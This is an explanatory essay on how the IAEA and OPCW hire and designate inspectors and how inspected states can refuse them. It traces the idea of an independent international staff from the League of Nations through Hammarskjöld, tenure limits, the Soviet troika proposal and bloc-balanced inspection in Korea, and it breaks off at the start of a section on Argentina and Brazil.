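# Staff independence, nationality and the right of states to refuse inspectors in international verification bodies

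## How inspectors are hired, and how a state can refuse them

An international verification body is an organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement, usually by inspecting records and sites such as reactors or chemical plants. Its inspectors are international civil servants, who owe their duties to the organisation alone and may not take instructions from any government. But each inspector is also a national of a state that the inspected state may well distrust. Governments have responded to this worry with two rules that are in tension. They have promised to respect the international character of an inspector's work, and they have kept the right to refuse individual inspectors without giving a reason.

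A verification body can staff itself in roughly four ways. It can hire independent career staff, balance the nationalities of its staff, let the inspected state refuse inspectors, or borrow experts from governments. Existing bodies combine these approaches to different degrees. An AI custodian would face the same choice. This proposed neutral body would hold confidential information about AI incidents for rival states or companies.

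The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is based in Vienna, and its statute opened for signature in October 1956. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All members meet once a year in a General Conference. Between those meetings, a smaller Board of Governors takes most decisions, and a Director General heads the staff. In October 2022 the IAEA put its Department of Safeguards at about 870 people from nearly 100 countries, including about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* puts the number of states under safeguards at 190. That is fewer than three inspectors for every two states, so the Agency needs each inspector to be acceptable to many states.

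The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which has been in force since 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Article VIII of the convention sets out a structure similar to the IAEA's: a Conference of all the states parties, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The inspectors are a unit of the Secretariat. They monitor the destruction of declared weapons and visit civilian chemical plants.

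### Appointment, designation and assignment

Suppose that Ana Duarte, a fictional Portuguese chemist, wants to become an inspector. Three separate decisions determine whether she can inspect a foreign laboratory, but people who speak of a state "rejecting inspectors" often treat them as one.

At the IAEA, governments have a collective say, through the Board, even in the appointment of inspectors to the staff. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Board decided on 29 June 1961 that the Director General would appoint the Inspector General and every professional-grade officer of the Division of Inspection only after the Board had approved their applications. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary still defines an inspector as an official whom the Director General appoints and the Board approves. At the OPCW, the Director-General appoints inspectors and answers to the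 Conference and the Council for those appointments, but the treaty text does not provide for a vote on individual inspectors.

*The Agency's Inspectors* (IAEA, 1960) describes two proposals then before the IAEA's Board. Under one, only regular officials of the Agency would serve as inspectors. Under the other, the country under inspection, or a country that had supplied it with nuclear material or special equipment, could insist on choosing an inspector for the team. The Board postponed the decision for a year, then chose to use staff officials.

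Designation clears Duarte to work in one particular state. A footnote to the 1961 memorandum expressly separates designation, which concerns an inspector's tasks, from recruitment and appointment. The state can refuse her by objecting when the organisation proposes her name, or later by withdrawing a designation it had accepted. After a refusal, she keeps her post and salary and can still inspect every other state that has accepted her.

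Assignment sends her on a given inspection. The organisation picks a team from the people already designated for that state and, in most cases, tells the state who is coming. In the IAEA's template for subsidiary arrangements, the technical papers that go with a safeguards agreement, "Model inspection assignment" is a form of its own. (The 1961 footnote uses the word "assignment" more loosely, to explain designation itself.)

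Duarte might also join on secondment or as a cost-free expert. Secondment is the loan of a government's employee to an international organisation, after which the person normally returns to that government. A cost-free expert is a specialist whose salary a government pays while the specialist works for the organisation. Either arrangement changes who pays her, where she goes next, or both. Neither replaces designation. Under the OPCW's rules, for instance, only designated inspectors and inspection assistants may carry out verification. The founding texts leave room for temporary staff of this kind, since under the IAEA Statute the Agency should keep its permanent staff "to a minimum".

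### The duty of independence

The wording of the duty comes from the UN Charter, whose drafters built on the practice of the League of Nations. Article 100 forbids officials, from the Secretary-General down, to ask for or accept instructions from a government or anyone else outside the organisation. They must also avoid conduct that might reflect on their position as international officials. Under the same article, each member undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. The United Nations' legal repertory, a commentary on how its organs have applied the Charter, treats the officials' duty as a continuing one, which a declaration on the first day does not discharge.

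At least on paper, Article 101 of the UN Charter puts merit ahead of geography in hiring. It makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration", and requires "due regard" for recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible.

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute follows the Charter closely. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any source outside the Agency, whether a foreign ministry or a reactor company, and members promise not to influence them. The same paragraph forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. The Statute also adds one hiring criterion that the Charter lacks. Subject to merit, the Agency must consider "the contributions of members to the Agency" as well as geography. A government that contributes a great deal therefore has some basis in the text to ask for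 posts, though a weak one.

Paragraphs 46 and 47 of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contain the same duty for staff and the same promise from governments. The Convention also allows only citizens of states parties to serve, and makes the staff responsible "only to the Conference and the Executive Council", both of which consist of governments. The IAEA's Director General likewise works under the control of the Board. So under these treaties staff are independent of any individual government, but routinely take instructions from governments acting together through the proper organ.

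An organisation can discipline an official who takes orders from home, but none of these articles penalises the government that gave the orders. The closest provision in the IAEA's Statute is Article XIX, which lets the General Conference suspend a member's privileges for persistent violations, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. A member seems unlikely to face that procedure for a single call to an official.

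The texts also leave open whether a state that has promised to respect the international character of Duarte's work can refuse her because she is Portuguese. The drafters of the chemical treaty evidently saw no contradiction, since they included both the promise and the right of refusal. One way to reconcile them is to read the promise as protecting Duarte from pressure in her work, and the right of refusal as governing where she does it.

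### Refusal at the IAEA

The IAEA's Statute alone gives an inspected state no veto. Under Article XII, the Agency designates inspectors "after consultation with the State", which does not require the state's consent. The veto came from the memoranda of 1960 and 1961, which share an annex on inspectors. The annex is a guide for negotiators and has no legal force until a state and the Agency write its provisions into a particular agreement.

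Under the annex, the Director General sends the state Duarte's name, nationality and grade, certifies her qualifications in writing, and consults the state further if it asks. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts her. If it accepts her, the Director General may designate her and notifies the state. If it objects, then or later, the Director General must propose someone else. If the state refuses repeatedly and the Director General thinks this would impede inspections, he or she may refer the matter to the Board "for its appropriate action".

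These rules became standard terms in the early 1970s through the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), the template for the agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 9 makes the veto explicit by requiring the Agency to "secure the consent of the State" to each designation. The state may object when it receives the proposal or at any later time, and the Agency must then offer an alternative. Paragraph 85 sets out the procedure, again giving the state 30 days to reply.

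The model contains no rule for a state that does not answer. Since the Director General may designate the officials whom the state has accepted, silence seems to keep Duarte out about as well as a refusal would, and with less friction. The model offers some protection against delay at the start of an agreement, when the parties should, if possible, complete the designations for the first inspections within 30 days of its entry into force. If they cannot, the Agency sends inspectors on temporary designations.

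Withdrawing a designation is quicker than blocking one, and Iran has used this right against experienced inspectors. The state makes a request, and the Director General must "immediately" inform it that Duarte is no longer an inspector for that state. The model does not require the state to wait until she has finished an inspection that the Agency has already announced. The announcement includes the inspectors' names, so a state can object to one of them before the team arrives. Notice of a routine inspection is at least 24 hours for facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week in most other cases. The Agency may carry out a share of routine inspections unannounced. The state does not see the names before those inspections, though it could have withdrawn the designation earlier.

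If a state keeps refusing inspectors, paragraph 9 provides only for "appropriate action" by the Board, but other parts of the model give the Board some more specific powers. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take a step that is essential and urgent for verification. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons, it can use its powers under Article XII of the Statute to report to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. A dispute over inspectors could in principle lead to such a report, but only if the Director General first judged the refusals obstructive and the Board agreed.

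The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives the Agency wider access in states that accept it and reverses the default on designation. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text. Under Article 11, the Director General notifies the state whenever the Board approves an official as a safeguards inspector. Unless the state rejects the official within three months of receiving this notice, the official counts as designated. The notice counts as received seven days after the Agency sends it by registered mail, so a state cannot delay the deadline by leaving it unopened.

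The Protocol also sets a deadline for visas, in Article 12. INFCIRC/153 only requires states to issue them "as quickly as possible", so a delayed visa can keep out an inspector whose designation the state has accepted. Under Article 12, the state has one month from the request to issue any visa it requires, and the visa must be valid for at least a year and allow repeated entry where needed.

A state with the Protocol can still refuse an inspector. It has three months to decide, up from 30 days, need not give a reason, and can still ask at any time for a designation to be withdrawn. However, if it does not reply, it is now treated as having accepted the inspector. Suppose the Agency posts its letter about Duarte on 1 March to two states, and neither replies. In the state with the Protocol, the letter counts as received on 8 March and she becomes a designated inspector three months later.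 In the state without it, she is still waiting for an answer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force in 2024, and the older rule applies to them.

### Refusal at the OPCW

Duarte now moves to The Hague. The rules there come from section A of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), and they are stricter than the IAEA's in several respects.

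The Technical Secretariat sends every state party the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience of the people it proposes. Each state must acknowledge the list immediately. It then has 30 days to object in writing, with or without a reason, and anyone it has not objected to by then counts as designated. Because the 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, a government could gain time by acknowledging it late. The IAEA's rule on registered mail avoids this loophole.

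A refusal bars Duarte from the state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction or control. If one state's facility is on another state's territory, both must have designated her. States must issue visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list, and the visas must be valid for at least two years. During an inspection, she has the personal inviolability of a diplomat, her papers are inviolable, and the team may use codes to communicate with headquarters. A government that suspected her could not search her notebooks, but it could raise the matter with the Director-General, or object to her and wait for the objection to take effect.

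A later objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, so the state would have to wait. Under paragraph 5, once the Director-General has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove any designated person named in the team. Together, the two rules produce a result quite unlike the IAEA's. Suppose the state objects to Duarte on 1 October, so that her designation ends on 31 October. If the Director-General announces an inspection on 12 October and lists her in the team, the state has to let her in, as the rules are written.

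Two more paragraphs guard against a state refusing too many inspectors. Under paragraph 6, a state must leave enough inspectors designated for the Secretariat to rotate them and cover absences. Under paragraph 7, the Director-General "shall refer the issue to the Executive Council" on concluding that refusals prevent the designation of enough inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work. The equivalent sentence in the IAEA's 1961 annex uses "may" instead of "shall".

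Challenge inspections have a separate list of inspectors. A state party can request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the inspection can take place at any location under the suspected state's control. Under Part X of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Director-General selects routine inspectors with the necessary experience and training, and submits the list to states under the same Part II procedure. A state may therefore have accepted Duarte for routine visits and still refuse her for challenge inspections. It has to refuse her in advance, because it may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspection request before the team arrives, and by then the names are fixed.

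Part X also bars nationals of the requesting state and of the inspected state from joining the team, a rule that section A of Part II does not contain. Regardless of her integrity, Duarte could not take part in a challenge inspection of Portugal or in one that Portugal had requested.

The requesting state may also send an observer if the inspected state agrees. As a rule, the inspected state should agree, and if it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their final report. Section A does not require such a record when a state refuses an inspector.

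### The two systems compared

The IAEA needs two columns here, because the answer depends on whether the state has an additional protocol in force.

| | IAEA, model agreement only | IAEA, with the Additional Protocol | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default if the state is silent | Not designated | Designated | Designated |
| Time limit | 30 days from receiving the proposal | Three months from receiving the notification | 30 days from acknowledging the list |
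| Reasons required | No | No | No, but the state may give them |
| Last moment to object | No cut-off, even after notice of an inspection | No cut-off, even after notice of an inspection | Before notice of the inspection; a later objection to a designated inspector takes 30 days to work |
| Remedy | Another name; Director General can refer repeated refusal to the Board | The same | Further names as necessary; Director-General must refer harmful refusals to the Executive Council |

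The most important practical difference is probably how late a state can object. A state that can strike names after seeing the team list can influence a particular inspection, while the OPCW's rules let it influence only the pool from which future teams are drawn.

The difference in remedies is smaller than "may" and "must" suggest. The OPCW's Director-General must refer a refusal after forming the opinion that it is harmful, but a cautious Director-General may take a long time to form that opinion. The OPCW's Executive Council then needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, for a decision of substance, while the IAEA's Board normally decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. A refusal therefore reaches the Council more easily than the Board, but the Council has more difficulty acting on it. The rules on refusal do not allow either body to impose a particular inspector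 on a state that has refused her.

The OPCW and the IAEA both send a state the inspector's nationality along with the name, and neither organisation's rules forbid the state to refuse on that ground alone. A government could reject every national of a rival country without ever mentioning nationality. If the rival supplied only a few inspectors, the total would barely fall, but the refusals would cause problems if those few included most of the people who understood a particular process. The OPCW's Director-General could treat their loss as hampering the Secretariat's work even if plenty of other inspectors were still designated. The IAEA's Director General could do so too, but would have to show that the refusals were repeated and would impede inspections.

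## The case for an independent international staff

The treaty texts are based on the assumption that an inspector such as Duarte can be Portuguese and still work only for her organisation. Defenders of an independent staff think this assumption is right, and that a verification body is of little use unless it holds. If inspectors answered to their home states, an inspected state would have good reason to hide things from them, and other states would have good reason to discount their findings. A finding would carry about as much weight as an accusation from the inspector's own government, and states can make accusations without paying for an inspectorate.

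The idea is about a century old, and it was not what the first planners of the League of Nations had in mind.

### From national secretaries to Article 100

*The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture Hammarskjöld (1961) gave at Oxford as Secretary-General of the United Nations, describes a plan for staffing the League of Nations. Sir Maurice Hankey, to whom the Allied powers had offered the League's top post, proposed nine national secretaries. Each would have had a staff from his own country, and the nine would have taken turns as secretary to the League's Council, under a Secretary-General's supervision. The plan followed the usual practice before the First World War, when international bureaux relied on officials temporarily lent by governments.

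Sir Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General of the League of Nations, used the vagueness of its founding treaty, the Covenant, to recruit an international staff. The Covenant provided only for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required". Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, set out the principle in a report to his colleagues. Officials should come from various nations, so that no country or group of countries had a monopoly, but once appointed they became "for the time being the servants only of the League of Nations".

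The League then wrote the independence of its officials into its staff regulations. *Mr. Hammarskjold, the Charter Law and the Future Role* (Stein, 1962) reprints the first article, which required officials to act only in the League's interests and banned them from taking instructions from governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter repeats that ban almost word for word.

Drummond also kept his staff out of politics. He followed the British model, in which civil servants did the preparatory work for decisions and carried them out, while politicians made them. He never addressed the League's Assembly. Neutrality is fairly easy under this arrangement because an official who mostly collates documents has few chances to favour anyone, whereas an inspector who has to decide whether a state's account of its chemical stocks is believable has more opportunity to do so.

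Hammarskjöld thought the League's experience had proved that an international service could work, but also that national pressure could undermine the staff's loyalty, as the conduct of the German and Italian Fascists had shown. The drafters of the Charter therefore wrote the duty of independence into the treaty and bound governments as well as officials. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the article at San Francisco in 1945, and the conference accepted it unanimously.

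Later that year, a Preparatory Commission met in London to set up the new organisation, and one delegation proposed that the UN should hire nobody without the consent of the candidate's own government. It argued, reasonably, that the Secretariat would need the confidence of governments and would gain it more easily if they had approved their own nationals. The approval would apply only to hiring, and the official's responsibilities would be exclusively international after that. The great majority of member states rejected the proposal because they thought a right over appointments would let governments press the Secretary-General indirectly. If a government can block appointments, people who hope for a post will also take care not to displease that government, possibly for years beforehand, and taking an oath on their first day of work does not undo the habit.

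After the vote, the UN still asked governments about candidates, because governments hold the records on their own citizens and the UN has no investigators of its own. The Secretary-General kept the final decision. Some governments tried to bring back clearance by other means, and in 1952 and 1953 American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US nationals on the staff.

The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General appoint staff under regulations set by the General Assembly, whereas the League's Covenant required its Council to approve appointments. The IAEA Board's say over inspectors is closer to the League's arrangement, but the Board decides collectively, so no state can veto its own nationals.

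### Neutral people and neutral action

By the time Hammarskjöld gave his Oxford lecture on 30 May 1961, the Soviet government was accusing him of bias in running the UN operation in the Congo and wanted to divide the UN's leadership among political blocs. He began with a remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there are neutral countries but "there are no neutral men". If that were true, Hammarskjöld said, the world would be thrown back to 1919.

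His answer concedes much of Khrushchev's point. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone worth employing has sympathies, interests and ideals, and some of these will be national or political.
2. A person of integrity can be aware of them and keep them from deciding official acts.
3. Acting this way can be costly, and it is riskier for someone whose next job depends on a government.
4. An international organisation should therefore rely mainly on career staff, and should judge them by whether their acts follow its rules, whatever their private opinions.

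The third step is a reconstruction. Hammarskjöld never put it quite so baldly, but his remarks on secondment make little sense without it.

Much of the lecture concerns two meanings of "neutrality". Some critics wanted international officials to avoid taking a stand on any controversial question. Hammarskjöld thought this demand incompatible with the Charter, since the Security Council and the General Assembly could give the Secretary-General tasks that required him to take a stand. He did accept a duty to remain uninfluenced by national or group interests while doing so. The distinction matters for inspectors because a report that a government has hidden nerve agent is highly controversial, but on his account it may still be neutral.

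At a press conference two weeks later he said more briefly that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

The weak point is the test for integrity, which is mostly introspective. Hammarskjöld asked officials to keep themselves under the strictest observation, and held that one who knows himself to be free of personal influences, and guided only by the organisation's rules and by law, has done his duty. Even if that is true, an inspected state cannot check whether Duarte meets this test, because it cannot observe what she knows about herself. Hammarskjöld compared the official with a judge, who is under the same obligation, but people also trust judges because they publish reasons, face appeals and step aside when a relative is a party.

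He did describe some external checks. In his view, an official should look for guidance in the decisions of the governing organs and in accepted principles of law, and should report to those organs as fully as circumstances permit. On the Congo, he also consulted an advisory committee of governments with differing political positions. Verification bodies can go further, because much of their work leaves physical evidence, and a second laboratory can analyse the same sample. The OPCW also bans the use of nationals of either side in a challenge inspection, which works much like a judge's recusal. It is harder to check afterwards why an inspector swabbed one pipe and not another, or did not pursue a discrepancy in the records. Still, it is probably easier to confirm that an inspector acted neutrally than that a Secretary-General did in handling a civil war.

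### Secondment and the limit of one third

In 1961 some governments wanted the UN to replace most permanent appointments with fixed terms, mainly for officials on loan from their own ministries. Hammarskjöld objected that an official lent for a year or two is in a different position, psychologically and even politically, from a permanent one who expects no later career with her government. If Duarte were on loan from the Portuguese foreign ministry, she would know, even without instructions, which findings would be awkward in Lisbon and that people there would decide on her next post. The Preparatory Commission had reached the same conclusion in 1945, doubting that officials could fully subordinate their countries' interests while "dependent upon them for their future".

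Even so, he wanted some seconded staff. Some tasks required a diplomatic or technical background that the permanent staff might lack, and he said the seconded officials he had seen met their obligations and did valuable work. He advised against giving them assignments in which their nationality or status might embarrass them or the parties.

He opposed a Secretariat with a large share of short-term officials, "say, in excess of one-third", because it would probably put serious strain on the staff's ability to work as a body with exclusively international responsibilities. The danger would be greatest if the governments on which those officials depended doubted the principles governing their work.

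He gave no calculation for the figure, and his use of the word "say" suggests he did not mean it as a precise threshold. Presumably he thought that a few lent officials would pick up the habits of the career staff around them, while a large group would bring its own. He also gave no example of a seconded official who had served a home government from inside the UN, and his own testimony about seconded officials was favourable. His argument therefore rests on incentives. It may still be right, but the figure of one third deserves less weight than the reasoning behind it.

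The same reasoning applies to pay. According to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, the Agency has a policy against paying safeguards inspectors' salaries from extrabudgetary funds, which come from outside its regular budget. An inspector therefore does not depend on a particular donor for her salary. But the Agency also cannot use donations to hire more inspectors when its regular budget is tight. IAEA officials said that this policy, combined with recent inflation and a budget with no real growth, was a challenge for safeguards.

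### Seven years and out

The OPCW offers a career to almost none of its professional staff, and the IAEA offers one to only some. Both have decided that permanent staff also have drawbacks.

The IAEA has explained its reasons for rotating staff more fully. Its recruitment page, *Professional staff*, describes a policy under which a first contract usually lasts three years and total service should normally not exceed seven. The policy is meant to bring in fresh knowledge and to let member states benefit from the expertise their nationals bring home. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN bodies, listed further benefits in its report on the IAEA (JIU (2012)). Newcomers have direct experience of laboratories and nuclear installations, which keeps the staff as technically able as the national experts they deal with. Rotation also frees posts for women and for candidates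 from under-represented countries.

The same list also includes disadvantages. Turnover can disrupt work and damage institutional memory, the lack of job security may put off good applicants, and staff who know they will leave may feel less loyalty to the Agency. The last of these is close to what Hammarskjöld feared. JIU listed these as likely effects but had not measured any of them.

In practice the IAEA exempts many staff from rotation. The Director General can grant long-term appointments, renewable until retirement, where a post needs continuity and the holder's work is excellent. In late 2011, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals in the Department of Safeguards had one, against 18 per cent in the nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation departments. Fewer than 34 people left the whole Agency because of rotation that year. One would expect the opposite pattern if up-to-date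 technical knowledge mattered most in safeguards. The Agency seems to have concluded that verification depends heavily on experience that people can acquire only on the job.

Some of that experience takes a long time to replace. The IAEA requires new inspectors to complete six months of structured training, a sixth of a three-year contract, according to its job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025).

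A career service loses knowledge too, and may lose it in larger lumps. In the mid-2000s the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Agency's rule that staff must retire at 62. As the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* relates, it found that more than half of the senior safeguards inspectors would go within five years. Retirement still dominates the Agency's forecasts. Of the 1,136 regular professionals in post in June 2025, IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) expected 360 to leave within seven years, 277 of them through retirement and 83 because they were already on a final contract. (The second number understates rotation, since it leaves out people who will reach their final contract during those seven years.)

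The OPCW has been much stricter. In July 1999 its member states adopted a regulation that made it a "non-career organisation" and limited staff to seven years of total service, with a few exceptions. Later decisions repeat the phrase without explaining it. A Japanese study of tenure limits at the OPCW and the nuclear test-ban organisation, *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, gives the usual rationale of avoiding the bloat and rigidity of a permanent bureaucracy.

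States then argued for almost four years about when the seven years had begun. The American ambassador, Javits (2003), in *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, warned that counting from July 1997 would seriously disrupt operations, raise members' contributions and lead staff to bring cases before the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He supported counting from July 1999. The following month, the OPCW's 2003 decision on tenure set turnover at one seventh of the staff a year. It let the Director-General exceed the seven-year limit until the start of 2009 to avoid damaging the organisation's finances and operations. The tribunal has since dismissed two staff challenges to tenure policy, one against the OPCW, listed in the *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review*, and one against the IAEA, which appears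 in Fauth (2011), in *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session*.

Since then the OPCW's members have kept the rule and added exceptions to it. In 2014 they allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017) records the Executive Council's view that rehiring had become "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate. In 2023, 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the end of their regular tenure. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) adds that the pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain field experience, so the replacements were less experienced than usual. The member states renewed the scheme, limiting each rehired inspector to three years and rehired inspectors as a group to 20 per cent of inspector posts, and set a review for 2026.

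Two further exceptions also cover other staff. An OPCW decision of November 2023 lets the Director-General extend the contracts of up to ten people by one year at a time, for at most three years. In the same decision, the member states acknowledged that the tenure policy might limit the Secretariat's ability to do its job. An OPCW decision of March 2025 lets former staff compete for no more than 20 posts at a time, for a second term of seven years, normally after three years away.

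Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, describe talks in which the vast majority of delegations wanted modest changes to the seven-year limit on tenure, but some refused to accept general rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. The objection has some force, because a former staff member who returns takes a post that could have gone to a newcomer, and former staff come disproportionately from countries that already had staff there. Term limits therefore also help to balance nationalities, and an organisation that relaxes them for the sake of expertise may have to accept a less balanced staff.

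Syria is probably the best example of what short tenure puts at risk. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 26 outstanding issues that the Secretariat has identified in Syria's declarations and reported since 2014. Only seven have been resolved, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. Inspectors who joined in 2014 would ordinarily have left in 2021, with this work unfinished. In January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, which would be easier to interpret for someone who remembered what the previous government had claimed. The Director-General did not blame turnover for the slow progress, and the former government's concealment is a far more obvious cause.

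### Does a fixed term undermine independence?

Hammarskjöld objected to officials who would return to a government after a year or two. A seven-year employee recruited by the organisation itself is in a stronger position, and Balfour's formula of service "for the time being" never required a lifetime career. A non-renewable term may even help, since an inspector has no reason to please whoever decides on renewals. Some of the OPCW's exceptions weaken that advantage, because an official hoping for a one-year extension depends on the Director-General's goodwill every year. That is still better than depending on a foreign ministry.

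Finding work after leaving the inspectorate is a harder problem. If Duarte joins the OPCW at 38, she has to find another job at 45, and the employers who most want a chemical weapons inspector are likely to be governments, their laboratories and the companies she used to inspect. Even if nobody has promised her a job, she can guess who might offer one. The IAEA presents the return of nationals to their own countries as a benefit of rotation, whereas Hammarskjöld thought the prospect of a later government career made an official vulnerable.

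The benefit is also uneven. Brookhaven National Laboratory interviewed former IAEA staff who had returned to the United States. The move went smoothly for the vast majority, and most stayed in the profession, but several were irritated at how little their new jobs used their safeguards expertise. The interviews were few and covered only one country, which has a large nuclear sector. An inspector from a country with one research reactor would have fewer places to work after returning, and more reason to stay on good terms with the ministry that runs the reactor.

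## The case for balancing nationalities or letting rivals inspect each other

The oath, the long contract and the limit on seconded staff are meant to keep an official's nationality out of her work. Some governments have thought this hopeless because, in their view, everyone leans towards some country or cause. A verification body could then be fair only if its staff's leanings offset each other, or if each side had its own people there to watch.

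The best-known version of this view is Khrushchev's remark that there are no neutral men. In the article that Hammarskjöld discussed at Oxford, Lippmann took this to mean that the Soviet government no longer believed in impartial civil servants and considered the "political celibacy" of the British tradition a fiction in international affairs.

### The Soviet plan for three secretaries

On 23 September 1960 Khrushchev proposed to the General Assembly that the UN replace the Secretary-General with three people: one representing the Western military alliances, one the socialist states and one the neutralist countries. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian sledge drawn by three horses.

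His immediate grievance was the Congo, which had become independent from Belgium that June. Within weeks its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened and the province of Katanga seceded. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked for UN troops. In September the president and Lumumba each declared the other dismissed, and UN officials, led by an American, Andrew Cordier, closed the capital's airport and radio station to both men. This hurt Lumumba more, because he needed aircraft to bring in loyal soldiers, while the president could broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river.

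According to the United Nations record of the speech, Khrushchev said that Hammarskjöld condemned the colonialists as a formality but followed their line in practice. He blamed the UN's structure, saying that Western governments put forward a candidate who suited them, that this person alone interpreted and carried out the UN's decisions between meetings, and that the staff below were also one-sided.

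Khrushchev made a better case in private the next day to Gamal Abdel Nasser, president of the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria). In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he says that he has nothing against Hammarskjöld personally and that Moscow would not have objected to him as the West's own secretary. But he saw no reason to tolerate a Secretary-General who acted for the Americans, since he thought they would never tolerate one who acted for the socialist countries. Western disarmament plans included an international armed force, and Khrushchev said he would rather live with the threat of missiles than have Hammarskjöld command that force, because the United States would then in effect control it.

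This argument holds even if some officials are neutral, as long as a state cannot tell a neutral official from a hostile one and has a lot to lose if it guesses wrong. Khrushchev's complaint about how the UN chose its Secretary-General was weaker, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed Hammarskjöld but supported his appointment in 1953 and 1957.

Nasser agreed that the UN was working against Lumumba, but he put more weight on the Secretary-General's mandate and on the people who carried out his orders. He said his own troops in the Congo had refused to fire on Congolese soldiers when the UN command told them to seize the airfield, and he offered this as a reason to choose the right people. The episode also shows a risk of balancing nationalities, because adding troops from more countries cost the UN control of part of its force. Nasser's government had threatened to withdraw its troops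 if the UN used them in this way.

Hammarskjöld's first defence was that he had only carried out the resolutions of the Security Council and the General Assembly. This was true but incomplete, because the resolutions did not specify what to do about a radio station when a president and a prime minister had dismissed each other.

He objected more strongly to the plan itself. In his speech of 3 October 1960, quoted in Spijkers's *Hammarskjold’s grave and legacy*, he said that it would make it "impossible to maintain an effective executive". Time's *The Three Horses* explained that the three secretaries would have to be unanimous, which gave Moscow a veto at every step. In a verification body, such a rule would slow the work and also let a state with something to hide block a finding with the support of just one of the three.

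The Soviet side also wanted the three groups to have equal numbers of posts throughout the Secretariat. Hammarskjöld replied in June 1961, in a comment that Stein reprints, that many states would not want to be labelled as members of a bloc. He added that the scheme was contrary to the Charter, unrelated to geographical distribution and impossible to justify on grounds of equity. The socialist group had about ten of the UN's 99 members and would have received a third of the posts.

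Most governments sided with Hammarskjöld. In April 1961 the Assembly voted 83 to 11, with five abstentions, to keep a reference to the Secretary-General in a resolution on the Congo. Stein treats this vote as a vote of confidence. Moscow dropped the plan after Hammarskjöld died in an air crash that September and U Thant, from neutral Burma, succeeded him.

A weaker form of the Soviet idea survives these objections. If an inspector slants her notes in favour of her home state, a colleague from a rival state has a motive to notice. A mixed team can therefore be more reliable than any of its members, as long as the colleague can report what he saw without her agreement.

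### A balanced commission in Korea

The two sides in the Korean War had already set up an evenly split inspection body in 1953. Their armistice banned both from bringing in reinforcements. They could replace worn-out weapons one for one, but only through five named ports of entry on each side, where a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission would watch what came in. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

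"Neutral" here meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea. The communist side at first proposed the Soviet Union on that basis, although Soviet pilots had flown in the war.

The inspection teams had equal numbers from the two pairs. The Commission had two members on each side, so it could not make a finding that embarrassed one side unless a country nominated by that side agreed. The Swedes and Swiss complained that they could see little of what entered the North, while the Poles and Czechoslovaks accused the Americans of violations in the South. The members eventually submitted rival reports. In June 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South, the teams in the North withdrew too, and the Commission retreated to the demilitarised zone. A year later the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons.

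The even split was only part of the problem. Both sides wanted to rearm, and supplies could reach the North by routes that avoided the five ports, so inspection would have been difficult even if all four delegations had been Swiss. But the split meant that even a clear violation would produce two accounts, and a government could cite whichever it preferred.

The end of the Cold War also upset the balance. Poland and Czechoslovakia were no longer communist, and North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. A body that allots posts by bloc has to decide what to do when a country changes sides.

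### Argentina and Brazil

Paired inspection avoids the deadlock because it does not require a joint verdict. Rivals send their own nationals to inspect each other, and no one expects the inspectors to be neutral. Argentina's government only has to satisfy itself that a Brazilian plant is in order, without having to persuade Brazil's government.

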